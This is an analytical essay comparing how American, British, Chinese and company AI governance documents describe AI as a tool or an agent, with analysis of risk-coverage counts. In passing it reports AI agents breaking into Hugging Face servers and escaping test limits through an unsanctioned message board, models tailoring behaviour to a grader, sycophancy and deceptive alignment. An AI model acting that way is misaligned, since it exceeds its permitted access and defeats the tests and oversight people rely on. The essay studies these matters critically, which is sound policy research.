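Military directives rarely call AI a tool, but the American president has used the word in an order to federal agencies. Civilian governments and AI companies write for a wider public than defence ministries do, so their vocabulary is more likely to spread. The same four questions apply to their texts: who acts, who causes harm, which model failures are mentioned, and who must provide what remedy.

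### "Neutral, nonpartisan tools"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It allows federal agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs) developed in line with two principles. The second is that "LLMs shall be neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their answers in favour of ideological dogmas. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of such a dogma.

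In context, the phrase is a specification, like the demand for objective models in the Department of War's memorandum of January 2026. It looks like a pure case of the neutral-tool framing only when read on its own. "Shall be" is the language of a purchase requirement, and the order begins by warning that biases "built into AI models" can distort what the models produce.

The order's examples describe models as acting. One model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its images, and another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people. The order blames the first case on the developer, for training that put DEI ahead of accuracy. The example matches Google's Gemini, whose image generator caused a scandal in February 2024. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. By that account,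 the model applied the developer's aim where nobody wanted it, which is close to misgeneralisation, so the order's case against ideology relies partly on an unintended failure.

The neutrality principle would not cover many such failures, because it bars developers only from acting to "intentionally encode" partisan judgements. A summariser that had learned to flatter its users would comply. The order's other principle, truth-seeking, is not limited to intentional acts. It requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". The summary that left out the evidence of a clinic would break this rule.

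However, the rule might not apply to the major's model. Trump told the Office of Management and Budget, which writes the guidance for agencies, to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems. The guidance must also allow for technical limitations.

The remedy has some force. Agencies must write the principles into new contracts, and they can charge a supplier the cost of removing its model if it breaks the principles and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) notes that the government is the technology industry's biggest buyer. But suppliers may meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), its specification or its evaluations. Of these, only the evaluations could show what the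 model learned, because a prompt or specification shows what the developer wanted.

### Unpredictability as an obstacle to adoption

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) came out on the same day, under the title "Winning the Race". The text, which AGORA's archive of AI policy documents reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), contains one of the clearest official statements that AI is not a transparent tool. It calls the inner workings of the most advanced systems "poorly understood". Engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, so its behaviour is hard to predict, which makes it "challenging to use advanced AI in defense" and other areas where lives are at stake.

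The plan recommends a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness against attack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency would lead it, together with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The plan also calls for a hackathon in which academics would test systems for faults, and a virtual proving ground for military AI. These measures apply to the model itself and could reveal dispositions that nobody intended.

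The plan's stated reason is that the United States could then use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security. It treats unpredictability more as an obstacle to adoption than as a source of casualties. It also criticises established organisations for adopting AI too slowly and calls for a "try-first" culture. An agency could consider the problem solved once officers were willing to use the systems, even though officers may trust a model well before anyone understands it.

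The word "tool" is common in the plan, particularly in the chapter on cybersecurity, which describes AI systems as "tools of both cyber offense and defense". That chapter still calls for systems that can detect shifts in their own performance. The chapter on national security risks is closer to what critics describe. It lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and new security vulnerabilities, then calls on CAISI to look for backdoors and "other malicious behavior" in the AI of America's adversaries, though the same search would be just as useful on American models.

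Two American organisations disagreed about how seriously the plan treats interpretability and control. ARI, an advocacy group, described investment in them as central to the plan and called unpredictability in defence systems unacceptable. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, listed interpretability and model behaviour among the plan's "high-stakes gaps" in its *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan does address the subject, as ARI said, but AEI has a point about commitment, since the recommendation has no deadline or budget. Whether anyone carried it out has to be judged from what institutions did.

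### The order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), fits the critics' complaint better, though it rarely calls AI models "tools". The order, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives agencies 30 days to strengthen the defence of government networks. It also creates a clearinghouse where companies and officials can share and repair software vulnerabilities.

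Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities" to decide which AI systems are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

A capability test measures what a model could do for an attacker, but not how often it does things nobody asked for. A weaker model may do such things more often. Officials with 30 days of access could test for both, but the order requires only the capability test.

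In the order's enforcement section, Trump told the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into computers, including people who employ AI agents to steal data. A person is at fault in every case the section describes. Six weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had told them to. The main American hacking statute, which the order cites, generally applies to people who access a computer knowingly or intentionally, so it is poorly suited to an intrusion that the developer did not want. The order's defensive measures would still have helped, because repairing a vulnerability keeps out both criminals and agents acting on their own. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of resilience.

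Two days after Trump signed the order, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, commented on it at a conference. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that he was worried about a category of "cyber weapons" that companies were releasing, such as Anthropic's Mythos. He said the companies had a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about their models' potential as weapons.

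Calling a model a weapon plainly treats it as a tool, and the danger Michael described was that others would exploit it. Yet he placed the duty on the manufacturer, whereas a purely instrumental view would place it on the hacker. An official who thinks almost entirely about misuse may therefore still ask developers to change their models. But the change he wants is protection against hostile users, and a model with that protection can still mislead friendly ones.

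### The British call for human control

British officials have moved further towards describing AI as something that could act against people's wishes. In 2025 the head of MI5, the domestic security service, warned of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". Lord Fairfax quoted the warning when he opened a House of Lords debate in January (Hansard, 2026). The government replied that it was acting to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable" (Hansard, *AI Systems*, 2026).

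The language became more concrete after the attack on Hugging Face. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister that several OpenAI agents had "escaped the test limits" by communicating through an unsanctioned message board (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026). She asked whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still sufficient. Although the agents are the grammatical subject of her sentence, she directs her questions to ministers and developers. Her wording did not have the effect Brookings fears, of excusing humans by blaming the machine.

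On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on other countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), proposes four guardrails for an agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should check their work. The last guardrail is that AI should serve purposes such as medicine and stay "out of the hands of bad actors".

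The first guardrail is about alignment and loss of control, and the last is about misuse. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI had briefed Burnham, and that its directors wrote to him that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations". The directors' letter is incompatible with the view that models have no tendencies of their own.

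The same announcement uses tool language when discussing a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham suspected "AI tools" had enabled. Its firmest measures address cyberattacks. A bill going through Parliament would make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours and would fine those who cut corners. To keep AI under human control, the announcement relies on a compact that other governments have yet to agree. Burnham did cite £500 million in new money for a package that includes testing frontier models, so the two risks are treated differently only in degree. The difference also has an ordinary explanation, since Parliament has long experience of regulating network security and very little of regulating what a model learns.

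### The Chinese texts

*如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"; 青, 2026) addressed the same danger in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, they might develop goals that people don't expect and even threaten human survival.

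This warning comes at the end of a paragraph that is mostly about other harms. Criminals have forged recordings of politicians and used AI to attack water and power systems. Military algorithms might misjudge a situation and escalate a conflict. The essay presents loss of control as the most alarming of these risks. It later recommends that governments prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control at all times.

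The text uses the Chinese word for "tool" in two different ways. It says AI provides "new tools" for governance, such as software that detects deepfakes. It also criticises certain countries for "instrumentalising" AI, meaning using it as a weapon in geopolitical competition. That criticism is about governments and has nothing to do with whether a model has aims. Counting how often the word appears in Chinese documents would mix up these meanings.

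Two other phrases fit poorly with the neutral-tool framing. The author wants humanity's common values to shape "AI's values", and ends with a call to ride AI well, like a horse that can run a thousand li in a day. 王 (2026), in *准确把握人工智能的发展逻辑与治理路径*, attributes the same image to Xi Jinping, who wants the horse to run both fast and steadily. Unlike a simple tool, a horse can act against its rider's wishes, but the thousand-li horse is a stock Chinese image for talent, so it would be rash to read a theory of machine agency into it.

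In July, a commentary on Qiushi's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (钟, 2026), had compared the agents in the Hugging Face attack to an exam candidate who climbs out of the hall and searches the teacher's office for the answers. The commentary denies that the agents bore anyone malice, and argues that checking each thing a model says cannot make an agent safe, because hundreds or thousands of individually harmless steps can add up to a route the agent's designers never imagined. It proposes defining what agents may decide, limiting their permissions and recording what they do. These measures address unwanted autonomous action more specifically than either American order does. The commentary also uses the incident to argue that American policy neglects safety, so 钟 had a political reason to dwell on it.

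China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later, sorts risks by where they arise. Some are inherent in the technology, such as bias and poor explainability, and others come from how people apply it. The basic classification therefore includes harm that begins in the model, however the rest of the document describes AI. The 2025 revision added a category for wider knock-on effects and a principle about preventing loss of control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers warned about in September.

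Other Chinese writers remain close to the tool view. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026) describes AI as first of all an advanced technological tool that humans created. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University collection, deals entirely with misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups. Its subject came from talks that the university held in Munich with Brookings and a Swiss mediation centre. Rival powers can discuss terrorists without admitting anything about their own models, which may be one reason misuse is so prominent in diplomacy.

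By contrast, the scientist Zeng Yi said in an interview with the party newspaper 人民日报 (2026) that the real long-term challenge is to align superintelligent AI with human expectations, and that present training methods may well fail to do so.

### Loss of control as an addition

| Text | Who or what acts | Who or what causes harm | Model-originated failures it names | Remedy and who owes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
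| Executive Order 14319, July 2025 | Developers, and models in the examples | Developers with an ideology | Untruthful or overconfident answers | Agencies write contract terms, and suppliers pay if they fail |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Agencies and companies | Adversaries, criminals and systems that fail | Unpredictable outputs, shifts in performance | Agencies fund research and tests, with no deadline |
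| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Agencies, developers and criminals | People who attack computers | None specifically | Agencies defend networks within 30 days, and developers may share models |
| UK announcement, November 2026 | Governments, developers and AI that improves itself | AI beyond human control, and bad actors | AI that does not do what people want | Governments agree a compact in 2027, and experts check developers |
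| Qiushi essay, November 2026 | States, criminals and frontier models | All of these | Goals that differ from human expectations | States build warning and emergency systems |

The British and Chinese texts add loss of control as a risk but keep most of the tool framing. Burnham still calls AI "a force for good" that elected governments should shape, and the Qiushi essay still proposes using technology to solve the problems that technology causes. Jia and Wang (2026) combine the two ideas in the opening lines of their China Daily article, *Governing AI before it governs us*, writing that every technological breakthrough "cuts both ways" and that AI might also begin to govern people.

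A government can consistently regard AI as an instrument it means to keep and fear that the instrument may stop responding. This combination counts against the strong form of the critics' claim, that calling AI a tool leads people to overlook that risk, but it is compatible with a weaker form. Executive Order 14409, which has the narrowest view of harm in the table, mostly discusses AI as a capability.

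Events may explain the change instead. In September 2026, when a party leader asked about researchers' warnings that AI could kill everyone, Burnham answered that AI poses risks to national security but could also supply "solutions to keeping us safer", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. By the end of November he was warning of a tipping point. An answer in Parliament is shorter and less prepared than an official announcement, so comparing them may exaggerate the change. But AISI's briefing came between the two statements, and new information about models seems a likelier cause than new vocabulary.

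### What companies write about defence work

Companies that sell AI to armed forces mostly write about who may use it and for what. Google's 2018 AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika attributed the change to global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI.

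Google's 2025 revision of its AI principles removed limits on use but kept the passages on unintended behaviour. In 2018 Google promised testing to avoid unintended results that could cause harm, and in the 2025 version it promises testing and monitoring against unintended outcomes. If defence customers had led Google to think of AI purely as a tool, it would probably have dropped these passages.

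OpenAI changed its rules in a similar way. In January 2024 it dropped a general ban on "military and warfare" uses but still forbade customers to develop weapons with its models. That December it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons company, to improve defences against drones. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American agencies and their contractors. Because customers can download the model, Meta cannot monitor how they use or retrain it. After release, such a supplier can do little beyond stating who may use the model and publishing tests of the original version.

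Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote in 2018 that the company would supply its technology to the American military and take part in the debate about how the military used it. In September 2025, Microsoft enforced a rule against mass surveillance of civilians by cutting off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The *Guardian* had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. A rule of that kind can limit how a customer uses the technology, but it would not address a model that gave the same customer slanted summaries.

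Palantir, which sells software for combining and analysing data, emphasises that its customers control their own data and decisions. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, does not use this to claim innocence. He said in 2020 that people sometimes used the company's product to kill. This position combines the tool view with the rule of responsibility. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, has instead defended autonomous weapons on the grounds that a landmine cannot distinguish a school bus from a tank, whereas a smarter weapon might. His argument abandons the claim that the technology is neutral, because it depends on the weapon's own tendency to select the right target. Anyone who makes this argument should give buyers evidence of how often the weapon selects the wrong one.

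These statements give the critics some support, because their rules concern customers far more than the models' dispositions. But a usage policy is meant to set rules for customers, so this focus does not prove that the companies ignore dispositions. The same companies describe their models' behaviour in other documents.

### Constitutions and model specifications

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long description of how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its version a constitution. The January 2026 edition describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have, and presents Claude as a new kind of entity. It gives the highest priority to not undermining human oversight, because imperfect training could leave a model with harmful values or mistaken beliefs, possibly without the model being aware of it. This account of AI contradicts the neutral-tool framing.

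The behaviour that OpenAI's Model Spec prescribes is closer to the tool view. In its 2025 versions, the model follows a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules outrank the developer's instructions, which outrank the user's. The model should not pursue goals of its own beyond what these instructions and the Spec imply. OpenAI does not assume that training will achieve this. It lists misuse, in the form of harmful instructions, as one of three sources of risk, alongside misaligned goals and errors in carrying out a task.

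The Spec also forbids sycophancy, and explains that the facts in an answer should not change with how a user phrases the question. The matched test of the major's summariser would apply almost exactly this standard. A defence buyer could copy the Spec's sentence into a contract and attach the test to it.

Both documents describe intentions, and no specification would have revealed the growing tendency to follow the grader that Højmark and colleagues found in the o3 snapshots. The documents also may not cover the models an armed force buys. Anthropic says that its constitution applies to its general-access models and that some specialised models it trains do not fully fit it. An officer would have to ask which document, if any, governed the model on the classified network.

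Anthropic and OpenAI also disagree about what makes a model good. Anthropic wants a model whose values could lead it to refuse an order, even one from Anthropic. OpenAI relies more on the chain of command. A military customer that wants every lawful order obeyed might prefer OpenAI's approach, although a model trained under either approach may not follow it.

### One company, two vocabularies

In its terms of use, OpenAI presents its models as a service and tells customers to check the accuracy of their output, with human review where appropriate. Material for researchers discusses AI as a mind. The company publishes work on models that seek rewards, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote an essay in 2026 called "An Alien Mind". *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China* (Parekh, 2026) places that essay among a series of warnings by leaders of American laboratories.

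A company's terms of use can differ from its research without being dishonest, because the terms assign responsibility while the research describes behaviour. The company can hold that users should check a model because the model has tendencies. The terms and the research conflict only when the company blames the user for something its researchers would trace to the model.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o and explained that it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback in training. In November 2025, responding to a lawsuit from the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide after long conversations with GPT-4o, it argued in court that the boy's "misuse" of ChatGPT had contributed to any harm. OpenAI thus attributed the first problem to training and the second at least partly to the user. The death came before the faulty update, so the two statements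 concern different versions of the model and do not strictly contradict each other. A defendant's lawyers are also bound to offer every available defence. Still, the case shows how describing harm as a training fault or as user misuse can affect who is held liable.

*Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had also worked at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that executives phrase things "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. If this is accurate, public company statements understate how far executives regard AI as something other than a tool. This is one person's account, and Coxon wanted to persuade readers that both companies were acting irresponsibly.

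### Who gains from each description

A supplier can benefit from calling AI a tool, which shifts responsibility to the buyer, or an agent, which makes the product sound powerful. A warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises what it can do. Messer (2026) goes further in *The death of humanity* and claims that everyone telling the story of AI doom "is selling you something".

Large laboratories have a subtler interest in regulation, because they can afford testing requirements that would ruin a smaller competitor. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it become a cover for "entrenching US labs" or for escalating the rivalry with China. That is a better response than Messer's, because a warning can be both profitable and true, and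 the tests of cheating by agents came partly from government bodies that have no products to sell.

Some statements are also hard to explain as marketing. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company's servers. Either statement might convince a customer that the models are powerful, but it would more likely give a cautious procurement officer a reason to delay.

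A company can profit from both vocabularies, so its choice of words is weaker evidence of what it believes than the contracts it signs. Executive Order 14319 allows agencies to demand that suppliers pay to remove a model that breaches the order's two principles. A supplier that accepted this cost for a model that slanted its summaries would be treating the model's tendencies as its own responsibility, even if the contract called the model a tool throughout.

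## Counts of which risks governance documents cover

Close reading can cover only a few dozen texts, so its findings may depend on which texts are chosen. Counting the risks in hundreds of documents reduces that problem. The largest such count is a joint project of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In the American federal documents it covers, AI that pursues its own goals rarely comes up, and each main kind of misuse comes up about three to four times as often. Unreliable AI comes up more often than any of these, so the balance between misuse and risks from the AI itself depends largely on how one classifies unreliability.

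### How the MIT and CSET map works

The map draws on AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar documents. MIT researchers use a language model to rate each document against a list of 24 risks. According to CSET, in the pilot they compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran it on more than 950 documents. The update announced in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) covers more than 1,000.

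The model gives each document a score from 1 to 3 for each risk. A 1 means the document does not mention the risk. A 2 means it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences, without specific measures. A 3, or "good coverage", means it sets out measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more. The document must address the risk itself, so a description of an oversight board does not count as coverage of the risk that oversight fails.

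Across all the governance documents it mapped, the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists security vulnerabilities, governance failure, privacy, transparency, and lack of capability or robustness as the most covered risks. AI welfare and multi-agent risks (those that arise when AI systems interact) are the least covered.

The Initiative asks readers to treat the scores as broad patterns. It found that the model tends to score a document as covering a risk when the text only contains governance language, and it published the map before finishing a systematic validation. It told readers of an earlier version of its *AI Governance Map* to disregard the high count for governance failure because the model had misinterpreted that category.

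Other studies give mixed evidence about this method. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, used the same 24 risks and compared a model's ratings with people's. Agreement on whether a passage mentioned any risk was 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a human coder, but only 0.43 to 0.72 between pairs of human coders, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), a model scored how closely pairs of AI safety documents matched, and its scores differed from human ones by one to two points on a five-point scale.

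Errors distort the counts for rare risks most. Suppose the model wrongly found a risk in 3 per cent of the documents that did not mention it. Among 684 documents, that would add about 20 false mentions to the count for a rare risk. A count of 261 would barely change, but more than half of a count of 38 could be false mentions.

### Misuse and model behaviour in federal documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses the map's ratings for 684 American federal documents dated from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. The table gives the paper's counts for the risks most relevant here, with multi-agent risks for comparison.

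| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38.2% | 71 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23.4% | 62 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 19.0% | 50 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 |
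| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 |
| False or misleading information | 91 | 13.3% | 25 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 |

Fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks, the three categories of misuse, each appear in at least 112 documents, while AI pursuing its own goals appears in 38. The gap is proportionally wider among documents that set out measures against these risks: between 48 and 62 do so for each kind of misuse, and ten for AI pursuing its own goals. On these figures alone, the critics are right that the documents are skewed towards misuse.

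Harm that starts in the model can fall under more than one category. "AI pursuing its own goals" is broader than its name suggests, since it covers any system that acts against the goals of its designers or users, including through reward hacking or goal misgeneralisation. "Lack of capability or robustness" covers systems that fail to perform reliably under varying conditions, which is also how misgeneralisation looks from outside. The convoy planner that had learned to look for paved roads would fail in a new country. A rule requiring tests in new countries would probably count as covering robustness, even though the tests might also catch the wrong goal.

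The summary that left out the clinic is just as hard to classify. A rater could treat it as misleading information, poor robustness, or a model acting against its user's real goal. If the document focused on the major's failure to read the source files, the rater might choose overreliance, a category that 82 documents mention.

One document may mention several risks, so the counts for separate risks give only a range for how many documents mention at least one. For the three kinds of misuse, that range is 160 to 402 documents. On a narrow reading, harm that starts in the model includes only AI pursuing its own goals, which 38 documents mention. A broad reading adds robustness and misleading information, and between 261 and 390 documents mention at least one of these three risks. Far more documents therefore mention misuse than model-originated harm on the narrow reading, but either could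 be ahead on the broad one. The true count for model-originated harm lies between the two readings, because robustness also covers ordinary faults, such as a camera that fails in fog.

The two most obvious remaining categories, security vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, cannot be clearly classed as either misuse or problems with the AI system itself. Security vulnerabilities involve an attacker, but the attacker exploits the AI system and may not use AI at all. The definition of dangerous capabilities includes harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and failures, so a mention could refer to either.

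Hung and colleagues measure what they call "documentary attention". Their sample includes proposals that never became law, and it gives a narrow bill the same weight as a major executive order. AGORA also leaves out most general laws that apply to AI but don't mention it. For example, a military test standard covering all software could require the right trials and still not be counted.

### National security documents

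National security comes up in 415 of the 684 documents in the federal sample, and 282 of them describe in some detail how AI should be governed in that area. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* likewise found that most of the 147 AI-related laws Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025 came from the annual defence authorisation acts. However, those acts authorise spending and set up programmes, so they are quite different from a directive on how a commander should use a weapon.

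By a rough calculation from figures in Hung and colleagues, documents that mention national security are less likely than others to mention false or misleading information. Hung and colleagues report that 44 per cent of the 91 documents on this risk, or about 40, also mention national security. That is roughly 10 per cent of the 415 national security documents, compared with 19 per cent of the others (51 of 269). The category covers errors that a system makes inadvertently, so it is a model-originated risk. Participants in a separate survey of 272 experts agreed that national security was among the sectors most vulnerable to it.

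The critics would predict this kind of gap in defence documents. However, it covers only one risk, and the national security documents may be shorter or narrower than the others. It also does not show that national security documents give misuse more space, which would require the same calculation for fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks. For AI pursuing its own goals, the same comparison would rest on 38 documents, and a few misratings could reverse the result.

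### Franklin's matrix

A smaller count, based on what documents require, gives a different ranking. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored 21 prominent laws, voluntary frameworks, company policies and declarations against 29 risks. Each document got 0 for a risk it did not address, 1 for a risk it only mentioned, 2 if it included specific provisions, and 3 if it backed those provisions with enforcement such as audits or penalties.

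The average score over all 609 combinations was 0.64. In this sample of instruments, chosen partly for their relevance to the most advanced AI, alignment and control had the highest average of the eight groups of risks, at 1.04. Security and conflict, the group closest to military misuse, averaged 0.73, and economic risks had the lowest average, at 0.30.

Company frameworks contribute a good deal to this result. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each scored 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the European Union's AI Act. These companies already run safety evaluations and hire people to attack their own models, so they can write specific provisions about this work. Franklin adds that doing so suits them commercially, because safe deployment lets them keep building larger models. Anthropic's framework scored only 0.3 on economic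 risks, and Google DeepMind's scored 0.0.

The companies do not account for the ranking, though, because they also scored 2.3 on security and conflict. Without those two frameworks, both averages would fall, but alignment would still lead, at about 0.91 compared with about 0.56 for security.

Eleven risk areas had almost no coverage in any of the 21 instruments. They included monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under observation while pursuing something else, and rules for systems that might escalate a conflict on their own. The group average hides the gap in monitoring because an instrument can score respectably for alignment by requiring safety tests in general, even if a model that recognises tests would pass them. A model's good behaviour can depend on what it has learned about the grader, as with the o3 snapshot that kept its promises when it had learned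 that the grader rewarded honesty.

Few of the provisions are binding. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that only 2 per cent of the scores were 3s, almost all of them for the AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. No company framework earned a 3. An armed force that buys a model therefore can't assume anyone will penalise the supplier for breaking its own alignment policy. The AI Act would not help much either, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

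Franklin published the excerpts and reasoning behind the scores, so others can check them. The scores are still one person's judgements about a small, hand-picked sample. Adding five military directives or removing three company policies could noticeably change the averages.

### Reports by American states

The strongest figures for the critics come from the American states. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compared all 18 reports they could find from state committees on AI with the 65 research documents MIT had used to build its list of risks. Forty-eight per cent of the research documents discussed AI pursuing its own goals, but none of the state reports did.

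Misuse, by contrast, appeared in 61 per cent of the state reports, close to the 71 per cent for the research. Half of the state reports mentioned disinformation or surveillance, and 44 per cent mentioned fraud. Only 22 per cent mentioned a lack of capability or robustness, compared with 56 per cent of the research. But 44 per cent mentioned false or misleading information, so the broad reading narrows the gap in the state reports too.

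However, the committees also neglected one kind of misuse. Only about 16 per cent of their reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, compared with 57 per cent of the research. Migineishvili and colleagues conclude that the committees paid too little attention to severe but unlikely events. That would explain the committees' silence about AI with its own goals even if the word "tool" had no effect. The committees did often cover some failures of the model. Half of their reports discussed systems that work less well for some groups of people, compared with 17 per cent of the research.

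Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the states. MIT selected the research documents because they classify AI risks, whereas a committee might have five pages to cover jobs, schools and hospitals as well. Most of the reports date from 2023 to 2025 and predate many of the tests of cheating and reward-seeking. The choice of witnesses may also have affected which risks the reports covered. New Jersey's report had 35 outside contributors, of whom 19 came from industry and three from civic groups.

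The state committees' reports show that official writers can discuss misuse at length and leave out misalignment altogether. Because state committees do not run armed forces, their reports are weak evidence about defence.

### Wording and risks in separate studies

The closest counterpart for military texts is *Towards Responsible AI in Defence* (2023), by Alisha Anand and Harry Deng of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). It compared the AI principles that states had adopted in order to find common ground on which they might build shared standards for military AI, rather than to count risks. A principle such as "reliability" names a quality that a system should have, so anyone counting it as coverage would have to decide which failures it rules out. One ministry might have only sensor faults in mind, while another might include a model that had learned the wrong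 goal.

Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach's *Talking AI into Being* (2022) examined the language of the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. It found that all four presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, although each attached it to a different vision of the nation's future. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such language helps to bring about the future it describes by directing money and attention towards it. Migineishvili and colleagues found that the state reports also made AI seem inevitable. Illinois, for instance, compared generative AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine.

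Inevitability is a different idea from neutrality. A government can believe that AI is bound to transform the country whether or not it believes that AI will do whatever its users want. Bareis and Katzenbach's work supports the general view that official language can shape policy, but it contains no count of misuse and model-originated risks to compare with that language.

The counts show which risks documents cover, but not whether the documents describe AI as a neutral instrument. AGORA's own labels cover where AI is applied, how it is governed, concepts related to risk, types of harm and incentives to comply. The MIT map adds specific risks, sectors, the people or organisations involved, stages of development, legal status and the kind of AI system. None of these labels records the neutral-tool framing, so the data can't show whether the 38 documents that mention AI pursuing its own goals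 call AI a tool more or less often than the other 646.

### A test of the critics' claim

A direct test would code the same defence documents for how they describe AI and which risks they cover. Researchers would collect every public document on AI, from threat assessments to test manuals, that several defence ministries had issued over, say, five years.

One group of coders would then record how each document describes AI. They would mark the description, the specification and the rule of responsibility separately, so Executive Order 14319, for example, would not count as describing AI as neutral.

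A second group of coders would record which risks each document names and whether it requires anyone to test for them. They would read copies in which "system" replaced words such as "tool" and "agent", so that their expectations about the wording could not affect their judgement. They would put plain unreliability and misgeneralisation in separate categories, and would mark a document as unclear if it required only "reliable performance".

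The critics would predict that documents describing AI as a neutral tool are more likely than others to discuss misuse without naming any failure that originates in the model. The following table gives invented results for 100 documents.

| Type of document | Describes AI as neutral? | Documents | Discuss misuse but no model-originated failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat assessments | Yes | 40 | 32 (80%) |
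| Threat assessments | No | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Principles and directives | Yes | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| Principles and directives | No | 40 | 12 (30%) |

In this invented sample, 35 of the 50 documents that describe AI as neutral are skewed towards misuse (70 per cent), compared with 20 of the other 50 (40 per cent). The type of document explains the whole gap of 30 points, although the totals alone seem to favour the critics. Threat assessments are mostly about enemies, and in this sample they also use the neutral description more often. Within each type of document, the wording makes no difference.

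If instead only two of the ten threat assessments without the neutral description were skewed, the rates among threat assessments would be 80 per cent with the description and 20 per cent without it, and the type of document could no longer explain the difference. With only ten documents in a group, a few could still produce much of the gap, so the researchers would need a larger sample. They would also have to count a passage only once if one document had copied it from another.

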